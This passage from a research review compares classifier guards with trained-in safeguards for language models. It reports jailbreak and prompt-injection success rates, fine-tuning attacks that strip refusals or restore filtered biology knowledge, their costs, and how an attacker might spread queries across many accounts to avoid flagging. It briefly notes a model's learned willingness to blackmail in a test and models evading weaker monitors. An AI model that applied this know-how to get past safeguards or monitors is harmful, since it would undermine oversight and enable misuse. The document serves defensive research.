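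Qi and colleagues also trained the guard on harmless requests with the same disguises, so that it would not treat a disguise as proof of harm. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the finished guard let 80% through. A version trained without the disguised harmless examples let through 59%, and one trained with no harmless examples at all let through 25%. Retraining a guard only on the attacks that beat it could therefore make it look more robust while making it much less useful.

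*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) studied attacks that lead a guard to judge harmless text instead of the harmful request. Attacks from held-out families succeeded 75% of the time against a guard called Shieldstral before it was retrained, and 0.8% to 1.6% of the time afterwards. The retrained guard performed about as well as before on ordinary content.

The retrained guard did much worse than in the first test when Kanwat tested it against an attacker who could adapt. A search program could query the guard up to 300 times per request and see its exact score each time. It got 47 of 50 harmful requests past the guard. Most of the successful attacks used an arrangement that appeared in fewer than 2% of the training attacks and in none of the held-out families. The attacks in the first test were also new to the guard, but they all resembled its training data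 in a way that the search program's attacks did not have to.

Kanwat's attacker could see the guard's score, which a provider can hide. Hiding the score and limiting the number of tests, as Bursztein advised, would slow this kind of search. Neither is possible if anyone can download the guard's parameters, because an attacker can run his own copy and test it as often as he likes.

### How public guard models compare

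Several companies publish guard models that anyone can add to a chatbot. Kanwat measured five of them on harmful and harmless text before attacking them. The harmless text included examples that guards tend to flag by mistake, so false positives would be rarer in everyday use than in this test.

| Guard | Harmful text missed | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 27.8% |
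| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 15.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 12.0% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 2.8% |

Of the five guards, those that caught more harmful text always flagged more harmless text too. Much of the difference between them may therefore come from where their makers set the threshold, and the largest model ranked only in the middle. All five missed far more than Anthropic's classifiers did in Anthropic's own tests, but their task is harder because they cover many kinds of harm at once, and most are small enough to run cheaply on someone else's system.

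Larger public guards do better. Qi and colleagues tested six of these guards on nine collections of harmful prompts. The guards caught between 54% and 89% of the prompts on average, and the team's own retrained guard caught 95%. However, the prompts in these collections are fixed. The DARWIN attacker, which could adapt, got more than 99% of one collection's harmful requests past each of two leading public guards, using fewer than four queries per request on average.

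A guard can also score well on published benchmarks because it has learned them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested public guards on well-known benchmarks and on newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91% on the benchmarks to 34% on the new prompts, the largest drop of any guard tested.

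## Controlled tests of safety built in by training

To measure the effect of refusal training alone, a tester has to switch off the classifiers. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, did this in the weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

### Refusals with the classifiers switched off

Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, and in one of its tests SecureBio asks a model to help evade that screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers off refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. The new model sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one before helping, but the user could still have applied that help to the dangerous sequence.

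The system blocked every request with the classifiers on, so testing only the finished product would have missed the gap in the model's refusal training. SecureBio reported the gap on October 30, and by November 6 OpenAI had supplied a version that refused every request even without classifiers. Developers can therefore repair such gaps quickly once someone finds them.

A score of 100% on such a test is weak evidence that a model will resist adaptive attackers. GPT-6 Astra, one of the earlier models that refused everything in SecureBio's test, still failed against about one in twelve of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks.

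Older models did much worse. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) tried nine published jailbreak methods on ten small chat models from 2023 and early 2024. The average success rate ranged from 33% to 74%, depending on the model. These averages understate the danger, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average was 44%, but the best method succeeded 99% of the time and two others almost never worked.

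One explanation, which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues put forward in 2024, is that refusal training may act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. An attacker who gets the model past those tokens may then meet little resistance. Qi and colleagues proposed also training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that the model learns to stop partway through. An output classifier is less vulnerable to this problem because it keeps scoring the answer as the model writes it.

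SecureBio also measures needless refusals with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that range from the most dangerous topics to ordinary science. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models' scores were stable between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. BioTIER measures how a deployed model responds without identifying the cause, so that change may have come from a looser classifier rather than from new training.

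### Attacking the activations during training

Ordinary adversarial training needs examples of successful attacks, which people or programs must first find. In *latent adversarial training*, an algorithm instead searches at each training step for a change to the model's internal activations that would make it produce an unwanted answer, and the developer trains the model to behave well despite that change. This can protect against weaknesses that nobody has found a prompt to exploit, although some of the changes may not correspond to any prompt a user could type.

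*Circuit breakers* also work on activations. The developer adds a small set of trainable weights at several layers of the model and gives them two goals. On harmless text, the activations should stay as they were. On harmful text, the new activation $h'$ should be orthogonal to the original activation $h$:

$$h \cdot h' = 0$$

The aim is to disrupt the model's processing of the harmful subject, so that it cannot give a useful answer even if a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

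In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They used questions about risky biology as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Against attacks through the prompt, circuit breakers suppressed this knowledge about as well as filtering the pretraining data did, with only a minor effect on general abilities. Adding latent adversarial training made little difference overall but helped against some attacks.

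Both versions failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, so an attacker doesn't need dangerous data to remove this protection. A company might also remove it by accident when adapting such a model to its own documents.

### Drafting an answer and then checking it

A newer approach trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. In OpenAI's version, *deliberative alignment*, the rules come from a written policy. However, a jailbreak can disguise a request well enough that the model does not detect a problem.

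In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the model use hidden reasoning to summarise the answer it would naturally give. The model then compared this summary with the safety policy and either answered or refused. Harm is often easier to see in the summary than in the request.

Cao and colleagues built the training data from ordinary and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless. They used a model without refusal training to answer the harmful ones, and another model to explain which rule each answer broke. More than half of the roughly 80,000 examples were harmless, including 29,072 that were worded like jailbreaks, so that the model being trained would not learn to refuse every oddly worded question.

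The trained models resisted a wide range of jailbreaks better than 13 other defences, refused fewer harmless requests and kept their general reasoning ability. They could also answer someone who mentioned self-harm with support instead of a flat refusal. The extra reasoning slows down ordinary answers, so the researchers trained another version to skip it on normal questions. That version was about as efficient there as the original model.

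Training on only 500 examples worked about as well as training on all 80,000. The method is therefore inexpensive, but the result also suggests that the training mostly draws on abilities the model already had. If 500 examples can train a model to check, a small amount of fine-tuning can probably undo that training. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can also read the hidden draft.

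### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Leaving knowledge out of the pretraining data can protect a model even when a jailbreak gets past every other safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of whether a developer can deliberately keep a model from learning specific knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on risky biology. They flagged any pretraining document containing at least two of these terms, so a simple text search cleared 91.58% of the documents. A small classifier could then check the rest, using 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

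The researchers tested two filters. The stronger one skipped the classifier and removed every suspect document, 8.42% of the pretraining collection. The weaker one did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, then used the classifier to choose which suspect documents to remove in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, which included more specialised text. In that phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word search alone would have removed.

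The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects related to bioweapons. Always choosing the longest answer on this test scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense showed no apparent loss.

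The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the papers that had supplied the key terms. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it had undone the circuit breakers.

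The filtered models' main weakness was that they could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, but the models with circuit breakers did not.

| Attack | Filtered pretraining data | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
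| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Resists | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails at least ten times sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Combining the two defences gave the best overall protection but still failed against the attack in the last row. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could often read it without the model's help. A model might still help a lot if the passages are hard to understand or the task requires combining many of them.

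This weakness can be useful on a hosted service. The developer could give trusted biologists a version connected to a database of sensitive papers, and everyone else the same model without the database.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the risky papers with subtle errors or obvious nonsense, and added the results to the training data. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

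### Knowledge is easier to filter than behaviour

Filtering pretraining data works less well against bad behaviour than against precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which developers removed toxic or harmful text from the pretraining data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance can develop without any particular document.

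Google DeepMind researchers had similar trouble filtering fine-tuning examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that a model had picked up from answers written by an earlier model, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in an artificial test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, filtering the examples did not remove these traits, but having a different model write the answers did. The researchers could not identify which features of the remaining data still carried the traits.

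Data filtering is therefore better suited to keeping virology knowledge out of a model than to making the model refuse to help with fraud, because writing a scam letter takes little knowledge beyond what an ordinary business letter requires.

### How much protection 10,000 steps buys

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50.

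Fine-tuning a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000 in computing, assuming that the same amount of text is enough and that the cost grows in proportion to the model's size. That might deter a curious student, but not a well-funded group.

Good training text may be much harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, about 4,000 times the computing cost of the attack. They are a fairly harmless substitute for text that would teach someone to build a weapon, which might take even more expertise to assemble. But an attacker who assembles such text can share it, and later attackers then pay only for the computing.

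An attacker also needs to know how to fine-tune a model, though AI agents may soon do the fine-tuning for them. In another of SecureBio's tests, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. An unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra, without biological safeguards, reached between 78% and 107% of the published performance across the tasks.

### When the missing data are public

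Maiwald and colleagues, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, tested training-data filtering in a case where an attacker can easily get the removed data. They studied *protein language models*, which learn from sequences of amino acids as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, an ability that could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

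The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a sequence, rank the effects of mutations and predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

Filtering affected predictions for viral proteins much more than for other proteins, and the effect on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with the viral data removed. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

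The filter's effect varied greatly among viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's drop in performance at filling in viral sequences. For some other families, the model lost almost no ability to predict mutations. A good average can therefore hide viruses on which the filter had very little effect.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to match an unfiltered model's ability to fill in viral sequences, with costs calculated at $4 per hour for a specialised AI chip.

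| Parameters | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.2 to 0.4 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 3.4 to 3.8 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 12 to 20 | $47 to $79 |

Recovering the ability to predict mutations took fewer resources. The resources needed rose with model size on both tasks, so much larger models might be harder to restore. At these sizes, though, filtering is a minor obstacle to anyone who has the data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective "but not necessarily durable", and notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights.

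Fine-tuning on permitted data restored part of the missing ability. After training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the 3-billion-parameter model had closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so a gap remained. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text restored nothing, but such text has much less in common with virology than measurements of non-viral proteins have with measurements of viral ones.

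*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* likewise reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore filtered knowledge in some cases. A linear readout of a model's internal activations could also extract useful signals about viruses without retraining.

None of these tests measures whether a person could cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a family of models that is relatively weak on viruses. When they left only some virus families out of the training data, the models mostly stayed weak on those families and did not make up the loss by learning from the others. If a dangerous dataset is not public, keeping it private may therefore work better than removing it from one developer's training data.

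### Finer filters and removable modules

Better filtering of training data might make attacks harder. The methods in *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, which discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise ordinary article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes experiments that instead hide individual tokens during training. The experiments used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous subject, and the largest model trained had 1.8 billion parameters.

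They measured the effect by how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. For their largest model, token filtering had the same effect as dividing the training compute by more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered model scored near chance, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

In this experiment, the models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than the model trained on unfiltered data. This result counts against the concern that filtering might leave a model unable to recognise a dangerous request, and so unable to refuse it. A developer may therefore be able to combine data filtering with refusal training without weakening either.

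Results can be more modest with real weapons material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. This preserved useful abilities and lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, so much of what the test measured remained.

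Another drawback of filtering training data is that it withholds the knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but each model would need its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a way to get several versions from one run.

One method adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. During training on virology papers, the virology module is always active and learns from every batch, while the main network learns from only some of them. The developer can later switch off the virology module for most users and leave it on for a virus laboratory.

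In a trial with children's stories, the modules closely reproduced five separately filtered models. On topics the developer wanted to keep, the modular model performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 95% as much compute, compared with 96% for the separately filtered models. The method also worked with papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and its effect grew with size in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

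Roland and colleagues found that their models resisted fine-tuning about as well as models trained on filtered data, but their attack used only about 0.5 million tokens for each subject, roughly 1/600 as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

### Unlearning after the model is finished

Unlearning would be more convenient than filtering the pretraining data, because a developer could apply it to an existing model without repeating the pretraining, but so far it has been much easier to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues summarise earlier work in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored the supposedly missing ability at negligible cost.

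Direct comparisons favour keeping knowledge out of a model over removing it later. Token filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method, and Roland and colleagues' modules also held up substantially better than unlearning. If unlearning only hides the knowledge behind the thin "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues described, fine-tuning can restore it with less data than it would take to teach it from scratch.

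Published claims for tamper-resistant models also need caution. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a finding that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries, because an attacker can change the learning rate, the data or the order of the attacks and needs only one combination to work.

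*TamperBench* applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models under a common procedure to make comparisons fairer. *Deep Ignorance* included more fine-tuning than the earlier studies its team reviewed, but the same team built the filter and chose the attacks. The team says a different attack might do better.

### Published and stolen weights

Training matters most when the developer no longer controls the computer that runs the model, because any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Someone who steals a closed model's weights, like a user of an open-weight model, can run the model without the classifiers. The developer cannot close that person's account, review their requests or update a filter on their machine.

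Some trained safeguards are of little use against an attacker who can fine-tune the model. Refusal training is built into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it for very little money. Fine-tuning can also defeat circuit breakers, even without dangerous data. Filtering the pretraining data lasts longest, because the attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes suitable text and computing power. If that text is in a public database, as with viral proteins, even this advantage is small.

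A thief may also take more than the public version. A developer can leave the virology module out of a modular model it publishes, but someone who steals the full weights gets that module too. Similarly, a filtered model offers little protection if the company keeps an unfiltered one on the same servers.

Open-weight models limit how long the filters around closed models can delay an attacker. AISI found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same cyber abilities as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. An attacker who cannot get past a closed model's classifiers may therefore be able to download a similarly capable model within a year.

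Developers of open models can publish an improved version, but they cannot recall the old one, as the University of Oxford (2025) noted when it announced *Deep Ignorance*.

### Mistakes that surface after pretraining

If a developer discovers that its data filter missed an important collection of virology papers, the only sure remedy is to pretrain the model again, then repeat the later training stages and safety tests. The same is true of poisoned pretraining data.

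In *Deep Ignorance*, pretraining used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the fine-tuning attack. Correcting the filter would therefore take about 1,800 times as much computing as undoing the filter's effect. By contrast, OpenAI took about a week to fix the refusal training in the case that SecureBio found.

The developer could try unlearning or circuit breakers as a temporary fix. This may be enough to block ordinary attempts on a hosted model, where users cannot freely fine-tune the weights, but on an open model it would replace the most durable protection with one of the weakest.

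Roland and colleagues' modules may reduce the damage from missed documents. When the researchers left some of the sensitive data unlabelled, their method removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did. Unlabelled sensitive text can still activate what the main network has learned, but the module already holds much of the knowledge of the subject.

Filtering out too much training data is easier to correct than filtering out too little. Experiments show that an attacker can easily restore missing knowledge, and a developer can do the same. A company that has filtered out too much biology could fine-tune a separate version for approved laboratories and keep the original for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, even though this removed harmless documents whose value might not show up in standard tests.

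## Comparing the two by the effort an attacker needs

In most tests so far, attackers faced either a filter or a trained model, and each test had its own rules. A bounty hunter hoping for $35,000 and a search program limited to 300 queries are very different attackers, so comparing their results does not show which kind of control is harder to beat. That would require giving the same attacker the same task against both controls and measuring the effort each takes to beat. A few studies come close to doing this.

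### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks on most of them, but their tests used old attacks or programs not designed to beat the defences. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence. They used programs that revised an attack after each result, and they held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

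Two of the defences were tested against jailbreaks and ten against *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | More than 95% |
| Training | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 4 | About 90% or more against three, 71% against the other |
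| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 76% to 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

The lower attack success rates against filters are weak evidence that filters are harder to beat. Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates may not be comparable, because they tested different defences on different tasks. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, since they were testing whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. The search program had access to each filter's confidence score, which Bursztein advised providers to hide. Three of the four filters were small classifiers trained on known attacks, much simpler than those that protect Claude.

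People did better than the programs. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search program succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. A defence that withstands an automated attack may therefore still fail when many people try to break it.

### The same model with and without filters

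One set of results allows a more direct comparison. The search program attacked Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and a version of that model trained to resist prompt injection. It attacked each model without a filter and then behind each of the four filters. The table shows how often it succeeded within 800 queries and, for the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success.

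| Filter | Success, original model | Median queries | Success, trained model | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 22 | 94% | 61 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |

Training alone raised the median number of queries an attacker needed from 14 to 37. Three of the filters alone raised it only to 22, but the filter PIGuard raised it to 45. No attack succeeded in 39% of scenarios with PIGuard, compared with 4% with training.

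However, PIGuard cut the share of normal tasks the original model completed from 57% to 31%, while the trained version completed 73%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep what resistance they showed if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

Attackers needed more queries to beat both controls together than to beat either one alone. If the two effects multiplied, a filter that raises the median number of queries per successful attack from 14 to 22 would raise the trained model's median from 37 to about 58. The three filters of that strength raised it to 53.5, 61 and 70. By the same calculation, PIGuard would have raised it to 119, but the median reached only 93. Even against the strongest combination, successful attackers typically needed fewer than 100 queries.

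The choice of model mattered as much as either control. With no added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini withstood 25% of the attacks, and the successful attacks took a median of 58 queries.

### A trained check against a separate classifier

Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches on jailbreaks. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to check a summary of its own answer. They left another copy unchanged and added gpt-oss-safeguard, an open 20-billion-parameter classifier from OpenAI. They sent both systems 313 harmful requests, first as written and then disguised by three published jailbreak methods. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

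| Form of the request | Original model | Original model with the classifier | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| PAIR | 65% | 29% | 10% |
| PAP | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepInception | 48% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The trained model did better than the system with the classifier on two of the three jailbreak methods and equally well on the third. It gave one more harmful answer to undisguised requests.

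The trained model won only on PAIR and PAP, the two methods that had supplied examples for its training. It tied with the other system on DeepInception, which it had not trained on. The jailbreaks were fixed in advance, and the PAIR prompts, for instance, came from attacks on a different model, so the test does not show how either defence would hold up once an attacker studied it. The classifier that judged the answers had also helped to select the trained model's examples, which may have favoured that model.

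The classifier was not an especially strong one either, missing 43.5% of harmful text in Kanwat's comparison of public guards. The result shows that good training can beat a general-purpose filter on familiar attacks, but not that it can beat a classifier built for one dangerous subject.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures effort as the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's testers found one in every system they tried. These jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, whereas jailbreaks usually make a model less competent.

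An expert took about 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in one leading system, which then complied with 98% of harmful biology requests. For another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack, which worked on 89% of requests. At $100 an hour, the expert's time would cost about $17 for the first jailbreak and more than $700 for the second. A beginner would need far longer, but could buy or copy an expert's jailbreak.

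Not every system improved this much. The institute also compared recent systems with one another:

| Comparison | Easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two providers, both on biology | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| One model on two subjects | 10 minutes outside biology | 5 hours on biology |
| Open and closed weights | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded ($R^2 = 0.097$). The AI Security Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into defences. Greater capability can even help an attacker if it lets them communicate with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret.

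### Did the classifiers make the difference?

These times are for whole systems, which the developers had improved in several ways at once. The AI Security Institute credits better safety training, additional monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks, but does not say how much each contributed.

The same model took 30 times as long to jailbreak on biology as on the other subject. The institute notes that developers may build a monitoring model for only one kind of misuse, which leaves other subjects to the model's trained refusals. If that happened here, jailbreaking took 10 minutes against trained refusals alone and 5 hours against refusals plus a dedicated monitoring model.

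Another possible explanation is that the developer put more work into refusals on biology than on other subjects. The institute also points out that developers can more easily block the kinds of requests that have few harmless uses.

The effort an attacker needs also differs between subjects when there is no filter. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, within one unfiltered model, the computing power an attacker needed differed by up to about five times between kinds of harm. That is much less than the 30-fold difference in expert hours, although computing power and expert hours are different measures.

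Anthropic's early automated test also supports classifiers, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, although nobody had adapted those jailbreaks to the classifiers. Overall, the evidence favours dedicated classifiers over refusal training alone, but no published test has given the same adaptive attacker an equal budget against each.

### What an automated attack costs

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the effort of attacking trained models by counting the arithmetic operations an attacker needs before half of the harmful requests succeed. They used open models with no filter around them. The count includes running the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge that scores the answers.

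One of the model families, Tulu 3, has public versions from each stage of its training, so comparing them shows how each stage changes the effort an attacker needs. The figures below are for the one of three attack methods that takes the least effort.

| Version of Tulu 3 | Operations needed (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Before any assistant training | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | 52.4 |
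| After training on preferences | 40.9 |
| After training on automatically scored tasks | 25.7 |

The attack took almost six times as much effort after the first stage, but the later stages removed about 60% of that increase. A developer who tests only an early version could therefore overestimate how well the finished model will resist the attack.

Training aimed specifically at safety also had mixed effects. A version of Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) with this training took 43% more computation to attack than the ordinary version with one method, and 16% more with another. But a third method, which uses the model's gradients, was more effective against the safety-trained version, succeeding within ten steps on 67% of requests, compared with 36% for the ordinary version.

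These attacks are very cheap. The most expensive method took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to attack 200 requests, which is at most 20 cents per request at $4 an hour. The cheapest took at most an hour, or 2 cents per request, and succeeded on 90% of requests to the finished Tulu 3 model.

Filtered systems have taken more effort to attack, but not a prohibitive amount. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that its automated attack on two leading classifiers, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, took a few hundred dollars and more than 600,000 queries for each, and triggered many flags.

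An attacker can easily afford a few hundred dollars. Sending 600,000 queries unnoticed is much harder, but a filter that checks each exchange separately can't detect the volume. If the classifier flags only 1% of the queries and the provider closes an account after three flags, the attacker triggers 6,000 flags and needs 2,000 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts cost several times as much as the rest of the attack, and the attacker also has to keep the provider from connecting them.

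Developers therefore need to monitor accounts as well as single exchanges. They can do this with trained refusals too, by counting how often a model refuses an account's requests. Account monitoring protects only hosted models.

### When both sides buy more computing power

A single measurement of the effort an attack takes is a poor guide to the future, because attackers and defenders can both increase their effort. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how the balance changes. They turned language models of many sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, into classifiers for tasks that included spotting spam. They then attacked the classifiers, retrained many of them on the successful attacks, and attacked again.

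Using a larger model did not reliably reduce the attacker's success rate on its own. On the spam task, the rate rose when the model grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Adversarial training helped much more, reducing the rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and to below 5% after further rounds.

The attacker's results also improved smoothly as he spent more. If $\rho$ is his chance of success and $\kappa$ is the computing power he uses, the relationship is roughly

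$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $c$ and $a$ depend on the model and the attack. With $a = 0.5$, an invented value, an attacker who starts with a 1% chance has to spend four times as much to reach 2%, and about 100 times as much to reach 9%. There is no budget below which he is certain to fail, so a defender can only make success more expensive.

Howe and colleagues then compared the two budgets. They plotted the computing power $A$ that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computing power $D$ that the defender has spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the points lie roughly along a line, which means that

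$$A \propto D^{s}$$

The slope $s$ was less than 1 for every model size studied, so the attacker gains when both sides double their budgets. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much, and one who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

The defender is better off than this suggests, because adversarial training is done once, while the attacker in this experiment needs more computing power for every message. In one test on spam, the defender used 0.001% of the computing power used to pretrain the model. An attacker who used a tenth of that amount on a single message then succeeded less than 10% of the time, down from 50%. Attacking ten messages would therefore take as much computing power as the whole defence. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage, because the attacker has to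 develop it only once.

The attacker in these experiments also had an advantage over outsiders, because the main attack used the classifier's internal gradients, which a provider does not reveal.

Larger models improved the defender's position. They needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and although each round took more computing, so did attacking them. If the trend continued, defence would eventually take less computing than attack. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the adversarial training compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much computing for adversarial training but ten times as much for pretraining, so defence would take up a smaller share of the total. The fourfold estimate has considerable uncertainty (2.6 to 6 times),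 and the training method varied with model size.

The benefits also depended on the attack staying similar. When Howe and colleagues moved the attacker's added text to other parts of the message, the larger models kept most of their resistance at one new position, but no model reliably kept it at another. Retrained spam filters had the same weakness.

A developer can also use extra computing power while the model is answering. Howe and colleagues cite work at OpenAI by Zaremba and colleagues which suggests that this can reliably make models more robust. Unlike adversarial training, this defence needs extra computing power for every request, including harmless ones.

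### How much a second layer adds

A developer who uses both controls does not have to know which is stronger, but does need to know whether they fail on the same attacks. An attack succeeds only if it gets past the model's training and then past the filter:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{passes model}) \times P(\text{passes filter} \mid \text{passed model})$$

If 10% of attacks get past the model and 5% of those also get past the filter, 0.5% of all attacks succeed. The 5% has to be the filter's miss rate on attacks that have already got past the model. Its miss rate on all harmful requests may be much lower, because many of those requests are crude.

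The last column of the table gives the number of independent attempts the attacker needs for a 90% chance of at least one success.

| Share of attacks past the model that also pass the filter | Attacks that succeed | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 460 |
| 25% | 2.5% | 91 |
| 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 100% (no filter, or one that fails on the same attacks) | 10% | 22 |

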